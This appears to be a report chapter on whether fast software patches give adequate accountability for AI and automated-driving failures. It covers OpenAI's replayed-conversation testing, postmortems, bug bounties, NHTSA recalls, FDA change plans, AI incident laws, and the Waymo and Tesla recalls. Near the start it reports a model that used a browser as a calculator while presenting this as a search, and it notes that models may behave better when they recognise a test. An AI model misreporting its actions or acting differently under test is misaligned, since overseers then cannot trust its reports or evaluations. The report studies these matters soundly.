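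The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, OpenAI might have predicted 15 or about 7. Some errors were roughly ten times larger. Before release, an automated search of the new replies would also have caught the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI identified in that period. A model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search.

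Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which makes the result misleading. When OpenAI used GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classed 5.1% of replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the conventional test material as tests.

This work weakens the claim that companies must release a model to discover how it fails. Some release is still necessary, because the conversations come from people who used earlier models. The method also cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and people may use a more capable model in new ways. Companies still need testers who deliberately try to provoke rare but severe failures.

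Outsiders cannot easily do the same because users' conversations are private. OpenAI researchers acknowledge on the company's alignment blog that the most informative evidence often stays with the laboratories that built the models. When OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that outsiders can use, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The results were still useful, so an outside group could perform a rough version of the check.

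### Reporting mistakes without fear

Staff often know about a failure before their managers do, and fast repair depends on their speaking up. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), describes how blameless postmortems can encourage them to do so. After a serious incident, engineers record what happened, what harm it did, how they responded, what caused it and what they will do to prevent a repeat. They assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. If someone typed a command that deleted customers' data, the engineers writing the postmortem would ask why the system accepted it and why that person expected it to be safe. Google traces this approach to health care and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal.

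An emergency intervention, such as rolling back a release, is a common trigger for a postmortem at Google. In these cases the repair prompts an inquiry, contrary to the critics' claim that a patch reduces the pressure to look for deeper causes. Senior engineers then review the draft postmortem and check, among other things, whether it examines the cause in enough depth.

Google also rewards candour. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described releasing a change that took down a critical service for four minutes before he rolled it back. Colleagues had already given him two small bonuses for handling the incident well, and the audience, including Google's founders, applauded. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages, but gives no figures.

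The best-known evidence that blame discourages reporting comes from hospitals. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, expected to find fewer drug errors in better-led units and found more. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 paper of the same name. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Staff separately rated their units and nurse managers. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its manager's rating for coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings matched exactly.

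Edmondson's explanation was that staff in well-led units were more willing to report errors. Two further results support it. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only because someone volunteered them, but only 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in patients' charts, which could easily have arisen by chance. A researcher who had not seen the error rates also ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking matched the rates closely, with one exception. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse in one of the punitive units: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

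The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson accepted that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected. It therefore cannot establish that open units harmed fewer patients. But it does give a reason not to rank AI companies by the number of failures they disclose, since the company that discloses the most may be the one whose staff speak most freely.

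Critics may object that a blameless postmortem suits the company too well. Google circulates its postmortems internally, so no outside body questions the company or can impose consequences. Defenders can reply that whether to blame an engineer is a separate question from whether to hold the employer accountable. Units in the same hospital face the same malpractice law, so the differences Edmondson found between them are evidence about how managers treat staff, but little evidence about whether a hospital should compensate an injured patient.

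The same distinction applies to the case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who meant to take a sedative from a dispensing machine but took a paralytic drug. A US court convicted her of negligent homicide. Carole Hemmelgarn, a patient-safety advocate, told Freakonomics Radio that such a prosecution "creates silence and barriers" and that the problem usually lies in the system. Someone who agrees can still want the hospital to pay. But punishing staff and making their employer pay are hard to separate in practice, because an employer that fears a lawsuit can also silence its staff.

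Even where staff are willing to talk, they may never look for causes. Edmondson and Anita Tucker later watched 26 nurses in nine hospitals chosen for their nursing quality. In 93% of cases, the nurses worked around a problem without telling anyone who might have dealt with its cause. If a drug or some equipment was missing, for example, a nurse might borrow it from the next ward. The nurses were capable and conscientious, but they met about one such problem an hour and had little time to do more.

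This finding supports the critics, because it shows skilled people making repairs all day while their organisation learns almost nothing. Google partly addresses this problem by deciding in advance which incidents require a postmortem. That gives engineers a reason to investigate even when they are busy and the service is running again, but only for incidents serious enough to require one.

### Bounties and disclosure

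People outside a company also find faults, and computer security has well-tried ways for them to report what they find. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who discovers a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a patch before publishing. In a bug bounty programme, the company pays people who report flaws. Both depend on reasonably quick repair, since a researcher has little reason to keep a flaw secret if no fix is coming.

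Some companies have extended bounties beyond security. Twitter used one to look for bias in the software that cropped users' images, and Rockstar Games used one to find cases where its software wrongly flagged players as cheats. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US research and advocacy group, examined this trend in *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, drawing on published research and interviews with leading practitioners. It saw promise in the idea but found no established good practice. It also warned that a bounty achieves little unless the company has staff and procedures to assess the reports and act on them.

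Who takes part also matters. A skilled programmer may be good at making a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions but not know how a benefits system treats disabled claimants. The Algorithmic Justice League therefore recommended recruiting community advocates and people from outside computer science, and paying them fairly. Existing programmes often pay nothing or leave researchers unsure whether they will be paid.

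AI companies now run several reporting channels, but outsiders struggle to use them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know the channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, while the one from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53.

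The channels run by developers were also narrow. Those at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted reports only about the company's own products, and most covered only security vulnerabilities. Google's programme recognised four kinds of prompt attack but accepted reports of three, and sent complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Such narrow channels are a particular problem when one flaw affects several companies' models. A researcher who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of five chatbots may have to work out five sets of rules and file five reports, and any company left out may not learn of the danger. Longpre and colleagues, who had criticised the lack of common reporting standards in 2025, found that recipients do not pass reports on by default.

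They propose a single form that asks a few questions to classify the problem, then requests only the details that apply. These include the exact version of the model and how the user accessed it, which developers need to reproduce a fault. With the reporter's permission, the system sends the result to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. The form accepts reports of incidents that have already hurt someone and of weaknesses that might. The paper describes the form's design and the consultation behind it but does not measure its effect on harm, so whether such a form leads to faster or better repairs is not yet known.

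The main objection to bounties is that they leave the company in charge. Companies usually have the right to keep a report secret, and the Algorithmic Justice League found that the platforms running bounties tend to favour the companies that pay them. A person who reports that an automated system wrongly cut off their benefits may earn a reward without recovering the lost benefits or learning who approved the system. Defenders can reply that a researcher who is free to publish can put pressure on a company that ignores a report, and nine of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow some form of public disclosure. That pressure is weaker when the company can refuse permission to publish, or when the person harmed has no evidence beyond their own case.

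## The case for repairs that outsiders must check

Some people accept a fast patch as an adequate response to a harm if the maker has to declare the fault, show that the remedy works and answer to someone who can reject it. These conditions come close to Bovens's account of accountability, with a regulator usually serving as the forum. The US vehicle recall is the most complete working example, and it already covers software.

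### How a vehicle recall works

A recall begins when someone, usually the maker, decides that a vehicle has a safety defect. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires a maker to notify the government and the owners if it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety. NHTSA can also reach that decision itself. Its investigators start with complaints and crash reports, open a preliminary evaluation and may go on to a longer engineering analysis. If they find a defect, the agency sends the maker an initial decision with its evidence and publishes a notice. The maker and any other interested person can then present arguments before the agency makes a final decision and orders a recall.

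NHTSA seldom has to go that far. In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at NHTSA's parent department, the Department of Transportation. The auditors explain that makers often chose to recall their vehicles before NHTSA pursued an investigation.

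Once the maker has determined that a defect affects safety, it has five working days to file a formal report. NHTSA's regulation *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires the report to describe the vehicles affected, the share of them likely to have the defect, the danger and the plan for a remedy. The maker must also supply a chronology of the events that led to its decision, including warranty claims and field reports, with the date it received each one. Waymo filed such a report about its cars and stopped school buses. The chronology commits a company to an account of what it knew and when, which investigators and injured people can compare with other evidence.

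The maker chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. Under the U.S. Code, a maker that fails to repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time must replace it or pay the refund. Dealers may not deliver a new vehicle covered by the recall until it has been fixed. The maker must describe its remedy at the outset, but it does not have to prove that the remedy works, because NHTSA does not approve repairs beforehand. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA’s Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018), officials generally do not question a maker's choice of remedy unless they have reason to think it inadequate.

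Progress reports follow every quarter for two years, then every year for three more. They give the number of vehicles repaired. The 2018 audit found that NHTSA did not verify the completion rates, although it had the authority to.

NHTSA opens a recall query to find out whether the repair itself works. Investigators examine incidents involving repaired vehicles and may also test the vehicles. NHTSA has opened a query into Tesla's Autopilot update and has reported at least 20 crashes of updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the agency has opened another into Waymo's school-bus patch.

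If a maker has not reasonably met its duty to remedy the defect, the agency must order it to take specified action. Any interested person can apply for a hearing on whether the maker has met that duty, but the agency decides whether to hold one. The agency can also order further letters to owners, or make a company speed up a slow repair programme when people risk serious injury. It has made some use of these powers. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists a consent order with the carmaker FCA US over its failure to remedy defective vehicles adequately within a reasonable time.

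### The 2021 letter to Tesla

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot because Tesla cars had hit first responders' vehicles. Morris (2021) reports in *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn’t issue a recall* that there had been 12 such collisions. In late September Tesla sent some of its cars an over-the-air update that helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) write in *What Is (and Isn’t) a Product Recall?* that Tesla did so without informing NHTSA or the affected owners.

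In a letter to Tesla on 12 October, NHTSA (2021) stated that a maker whose over-the-air update mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice. It demanded a chronology of the incidents, internal investigations and studies that had led to the update. For each crash under investigation, Tesla had to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or the outcome. It also had to state whether it would file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons.

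NHTSA's letter left open whether Tesla had repaired a defect. That was in dispute because a maker can describe almost any update as an improvement, and improvements need no filing. The question about each crash was a good test of such a description. If the new software would have prevented several of the collisions, Tesla would have found it harder to argue that the old software was sound.

The filing matters because the rest of the procedure depends on it. If a company changes its software quietly, outsiders get no dated chronology, owners get no letter explaining the danger, nobody reports on progress, and investigators have no declared remedy to examine in a recall query. Someone whose car crashed in August might never learn that the maker changed the relevant software in September. NHTSA also published its letter to Tesla, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to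 file recall notices* (2021) reported the next day, so the public could see the demand before Tesla answered it.

On the same day, NHTSA (2021) ordered Tesla to hand over its non-disclosure agreements with drivers testing Full Self-Driving, a more advanced feature, on public roads. The agreements reportedly discouraged testers from sharing unfavourable information. The agency's chief counsel called any agreement that might deter people from reporting safety concerns to NHTSA "unacceptable", because the agency relies on such reports to find defects.

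Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the word "recall" "anachronistic and just flat wrong". Musk has a point, since a car updated over a network does not go back to anyone. But the word also affects whether people pay attention. Canadian Food Inspection Agency representatives told Astvansh and colleagues that companies avoid the term because of its negative connotations, which could play down the seriousness of the harm to consumers. Congress could rename the procedure without losing much, as long as makers still had to file the report and write to owners.

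Tesla's recall of December 2023 came 26 months after the first letter. In August 2022, between the two, NHTSA (2022) told Tesla that it had upgraded the Autopilot investigation to an engineering analysis, and asked for more information.

### Approving the limits of an update in advance

Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does most of its checking after a vehicle is on the road. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, into commercial service in Austin. The same day the agency opened an inquiry into the data behind Tesla's certification, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

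The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. A significant change to a device ordinarily needs a fresh review. That requirement suits a pacemaker better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker sets out future changes. The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

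Suppose a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow it to retrain the program on images from those scanners, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in images not used to train it. If a version passes, the company can release it without another application, but it may not release a failing version under the plan. A version that also looks for tumours would need a new review, because the FDA never considered that use.

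Unlike the recall, a plan like this requires the company to show that an update works before patients depend on it, and the company cannot lower the standard after seeing the results. However, the company runs the tests itself, and the FDA does not review each new version before its release. A plan also covers only the changes that somebody foresaw. For unexpected dangers, the FDA has a separate rule, closer to NHTSA's, that requires a maker that corrects a device to reduce a health risk to report the correction within ten working days.

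Such a plan would be hard to write for a whole chatbot, because people ask chatbots for recipes, legal advice and comfort, while the X-ray program has one stated use and a measurable error rate. A narrower plan could still work for particular kinds of change. For example, OpenAI could have committed to testing for sycophancy whenever it changed the reward signals used in training, though someone would first have had to think of that test.

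### What AI developers have to report

As of December 2026, no law creates a full equivalent of the vehicle recall for general-purpose AI. California, New York and the European Union have instead passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
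| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large developers of such models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
| How soon | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for the first report under a voluntary code |
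| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Does the public see it? | Only anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 | Annual reports by the new office | No general duty to publish |
| Does anyone check the fix? | No set procedure | No set procedure | The European Commission can evaluate the model and demand further measures |

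The definitions of a reportable incident matter as much as the deadlines. California counts deaths or injuries that result from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control over a model. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer also qualify. The suicide of one user after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify. Under the EU's Act, serious incidents include deaths that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, so the same suicide could be reportable in Europe if the evidence connected it to the system.

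The state laws also don't require a company to prove that its repair worked. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer, but the violation would be a failure to report. An ineffective patch would not by itself be a violation. A company could file its report on time, change its system prompt and hear nothing more from the state.

The European rules come closer to the recall. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to report an incident's chain of events, a root cause analysis and the steps they have taken in response. They also promise to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can test a model itself, and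 can ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company's repair can therefore be rejected by an outside body. But the public has no equivalent of NHTSA's file, where anyone can read the maker's account and check it against events.

The US federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the accord's launch the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of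 the month to monitor the safety of their models, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An auditor could do some of the work of a recall query by testing a model before and after a patch. The standards and contracts that the companies adopt will determine whether any auditor does this and whether anyone outside the company reads the results. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who can discover that a repair has failed but needs a regulator or a board willing to act on the finding.

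### Can regulators do the checking?

Critics of patching doubt that an overstretched agency can judge repairs, and NHTSA's record gives them good reason. The Inspector General's 2023 audit sampled 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed the agency's own targets. Recall queries had a target of 120 days but had been open for an average of 488, and some of the sampled investigations were still unfinished when the auditors calculated the average. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. At that pace, it would have released six or seven during an average query, and investigators would have ended up judging a version that nobody used any more. NHTSA now aims to complete a recall query within eight months, about twice the old target.

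More staff alone may not solve the problem. The defects office grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet it opened about as many preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses each year as before. Officials told the auditors that they had received an overwhelming amount of correspondence and had to wait for answers from manufacturers. They also said they prioritized cooperative relations with manufacturers, which could conflict with rejecting inadequate repairs. The auditors did find faster work in a small sample from 2021, in which preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 296 days, compared with 617 in the earlier sample.

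More than a quarter of NHTSA's employees were leaving under financial incentive programmes in July 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025), although the transportation secretary said that the department had cut no safety-critical staff. USAFacts counts 545 NHTSA employees in May 2026. FreightWaves' *DOT may not be ready to take on automation safety* reported a warning from federal auditors that the Department of Transportation had not fully assessed whether its workforce had the skills to oversee automation in trucking and rail, and had not looked for skill gaps in data analysis or cybersecurity.

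Supporters of outside checks can answer that a recall puts most of the work on the maker. NHTSA did not have to investigate most of the 966 recalls it oversaw in 2019, and its power to order a recall gives companies a reason to act first. Others can help by pressing the company, as the Austin school district did with Waymo over the school buses.

This answer is weaker for chatbots. Anyone on the street can see a car pass a stopped school bus, but usually only the user and the company can see a conversation. To judge a chatbot's repair, an agency would need access to the model, probably records of its use, and staff who knew how easily the details of a safety test can change its result. The European Commission's power to evaluate models provides some of that access. A cheaper option would be to make the company pay for a test that the regulator designs, so that the company could not choose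 the questions.

### Does the paperwork delay repairs?

Defenders of fast repair worry that a company will leave a dangerous fault in place while it completes the paperwork. The recall procedure largely avoids this because a maker needs no permission to repair its cars. The five-day limit applies to the report, and the repair can come first. Waymo said that it had finished installing its school-bus patch on 17 November 2025, and its recall followed in December, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

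Requiring approval in advance could cause real delay in emergencies. A developer that finds its chatbot encouraging self-harm should not have to wait months for an official to read a new protocol. The FDA's arrangement suggests requiring prior approval for planned changes and a prompt report after urgent ones. The EU's Act adds a rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later inquiry into the causes. This protects evidence that a patch might destroy and requires only one message before the change.

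What the filing reveals also creates a subtler problem. A company may hesitate to release a patch that looks like an admission that the old version was defective, or may insist that it is only an improvement. Engineers who expect outsiders to read their chronology may write less down, as Argyris's work on blame would suggest. These effects are hard to measure because a postponed patch or an unwritten memo leaves no record.

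NHTSA has a partial answer to the first problem. In a letter to Tesla, it dated the duty to file from when a maker "knew or should have known" of a defect, so a company gains little legal protection by declining to call a fault a defect. Regulators can address the second problem by keeping some material confidential, since incident reports may contain details that would help attackers. But California withholds entire incident reports from the public, including the facts that would let an injured person learn that the company already knew about the fault. NHTSA removes only confidential business information and personal details from its investigation files and publishes the rest.

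## Do the repairs work? Evidence from self-driving and driver-assistance software

Critics predict that related harms will recur after a patch. Road vehicles offer a good test of this, because makers date their updates and NHTSA sometimes checks what happened afterwards. The agency has opened recall queries into two prominent patches, one for Waymo's behaviour around school buses and one for Tesla's Autopilot. In 2026 it also closed investigations into two other Tesla faults after the company changed its software.

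### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update that spread a fault across its fleet, by the same method that lets a company repair a whole fleet within days. Waymo released the new version of its driverless software on 20 August 2025, and it was in wide use by mid-September. It changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explained in its recall report to NHTSA that, under the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on.

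On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of media coverage of that one incident. NHTSA thought there had probably been other such incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

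Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Hoodline's *Austin schools blast Waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025) reported that the cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses 19 times between 19 August, the first day of classes, and 14 November. The district first contacted the company in late October.

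By then Waymo's engineers were already looking into a rise in such incidents, and they found the faulty behaviour that month. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a patch ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing 18 days after the decision and eight weeks after the first case it later traced to the fault. Defenders of fast repair can fairly point to that speed.

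The district disagreed. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, says that Waymo had assured them on 5 November that software updates were in place, but that five of the 19 violations came after that assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

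Those five violations are weak evidence against the patch. All of them happened by 14 November, when Waymo was still installing it, so some or all of the cars involved may not have had it. The violations are better evidence about the assurance, which the district received 12 days before Waymo finished the installation.

Waymo refused the district's demand to suspend service. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that company officials at first rejected the view that the cars threatened students when they met in November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo still held when it announced a recall on 5 December that its fixes were sufficient and that it did not need to stop at school hours. The suspension would have taken the cars off the road for about eight hours every school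 day, but Waymo has accepted interim limits for other faults, such as keeping its cars off freeways. Here it relied on the patch before anyone had seen how it performed over a full school term.

When Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, the cars already had the new software and needed no further work. Waymo owned all of them, so it had no customers to notify. But the filing gave NHTSA a stated cause and a completion date, 17 November, to compare with later incidents.

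More incidents followed. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" after the test. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, and its police had issued 25 tickets by early March.

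In one of the January incidents, on the morning of the 12th, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car's software prompted a remote assistant, a person who helps the cars through unclear situations, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board is still investigating the Austin incidents.

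On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported that the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

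### Did the school-bus patch fail?

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is compatible with a large improvement. About 13 weeks passed between the start of the school year and 17 November, and about 50 more passed before NHTSA opened the query. If the agency's count covers that whole period, more than half of the incidents would fall after the fix even if the weekly number had dropped by 70%.

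Austin's figures suggest that violations fell. The district calculated in November that Waymo's cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. The total then rose by six in the roughly 15 weeks between 20 November and early March, or 0.4 a week, and school holidays explain only part of the difference. These numbers are consistent with Waymo's statement to FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

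A count of violations is hard to interpret without the number of chances to commit one. Suppose Waymo's cars met 10,000 stopped school buses before the patch and illegally passed 20 of them, then met 60,000 afterwards and passed 30. Violations would have risen by half, but the rate would have fallen from 2 per thousand to 0.5 per thousand. Waymo's exposure has certainly changed, because it started service in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston in early 2026. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that the vehicles under investigation now make up only about three quarters of the company's fleet.

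The public can't do this calculation for Waymo. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that when NHTSA opened the query, it marked both the total number of incidents and the number that came from Waymo as confidential. The agency did publish a count of eight citations from the Austin district, far below the district's own figure, and the reason for the gap is unclear.

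Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". No independent confirmation has appeared, and Bot Mutiny could not check the claim. The available Austin records are consistent with it, since the ticket count in early March was only one higher than the number of violations counted in mid-January. But a car that passes a bus illegally gets a citation only if someone records the incident and issues a ticket. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A company that expands into cities with fewer bus cameras could also receive fewer citations without driving any better.

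Waymo also says its rate of crashes that injure pedestrians is one twelfth of the human rate (statements to FOX 7 Austin and in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). If that is right, taking its cars off the road at school hours could put pedestrians at greater risk, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. This is a serious argument against a long suspension, but it is weaker evidence that the patch works, since a driver with an excellent general record can still do something dangerous around school buses. Nobody was hurt in the incidents that Waymo attributed to the fault, but collisions with children are so rare that one autumn without any proves little.

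Human drivers often break the same law. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the programme began. In the incident of 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. Waymo's 25 tickets are a tiny share of Austin's total, but its cars are also a small share of the traffic, so a fair comparison would need rates per mile or per bus encountered.

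Pickford instead compared Waymos with human drivers, who he told The Texas Tribune tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". This is partly unfair, because the same software drives thousands of cars and encounters more school buses in a week than one person does in years. But a fleet operator ought to learn more from a ticket than a person does, because Waymo can change every car after a single violation, while other drivers learn nothing from one driver's ticket. Waymo paid each ticket on time, so it knew about them.

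The recall report also left some of Austin's violations unexplained. Waymo attributed 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, to the fault it had found. The district had recorded 19 violations over a period that began five weeks earlier. Some of the other seven may have happened before the faulty software was in wide use. If so, Waymo's cars were already passing school buses for another reason, and a perfect repair of the prediction fault would not have stopped them. The remote assistant's wrong answer in January led to the same harm in a different way. Similarly, a second software error in the Therac-25 injured a patient after investigators had found the first.

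The patch therefore seems to have reduced the violations without ending them, and Waymo declared it sufficient too early. Investigators in the recall query have yet to establish whether the original fault still contributes.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot controls a Tesla's speed and steering, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside 489 for reasons such as too little data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the steering by accident, and in 145, the car left a slippery road. The 467 crashes caused 14 deaths and 54 injuries.

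Investigators could estimate when the hazard came into view for 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In one fatal crash, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Virginia. An attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it. Drivers had crashed even though they satisfied the checks Tesla then used to make sure they were paying attention.

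NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a design that encouraged drivers to trust it. When a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while other makers' systems paused and then resumed. Autopilot's response could discourage people from taking part in the driving. Its name also suggested that the driver was not in control. The agency called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

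In its December 2023 recall report, Tesla wrote that, "while not concurring" with this analysis, it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. Its update enlarged the visual alerts, added checks on the driver when Autopilot was first switched on and made the requirements stricter away from highways. It also barred drivers from using the feature for a week if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

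Part of the remedy worked only if drivers turned it on. The update let them start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, which made it easier to tell whether it was on. NHTSA wrote to Tesla that this "is not the default setting" on cars that received the update in the field, and that drivers could easily turn it on or off (quoted in IoT World Today, *Tesla Autopilot probe intensifies 20 more crashes since last recall fix*). Drivers also had to activate a stronger slowdown meant to alert them when they had accidentally cancelled the steering (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). These features addressed the confusion behind the 111 crashes in which drivers had accidentally switched off the steering. A driver who doesn't know about that risk has little reason to look for either setting.

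NHTSA closed its investigation and opened the recall query on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives crashes after the update and the agency's preliminary tests as reasons for the query. The agency had counted 20 crashes of updated cars. In nine, the front of the car hit something, and in five, the driver had accidentally overridden the system. The other six happened on slippery roads.

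In tests with the driver-facing camera covered, NHTSA could not identify any difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver, PropertyCasualty360 reported. Some accounts don't mention that the camera was covered, but because of this, the tests do not establish that the update was useless for drivers who leave it uncovered.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy" to find out how little NHTSA would accept. The public evidence doesn't establish that motive, but NHTSA's questions suggest that it had similar doubts about the work behind the remedy. It asked how Tesla had used the science of human behaviour to design and test the update. Tesla was laying off about a tenth of its staff at the time, and NHTSA also asked which jobs at the company involved this behavioural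 work and whether those jobs still existed.

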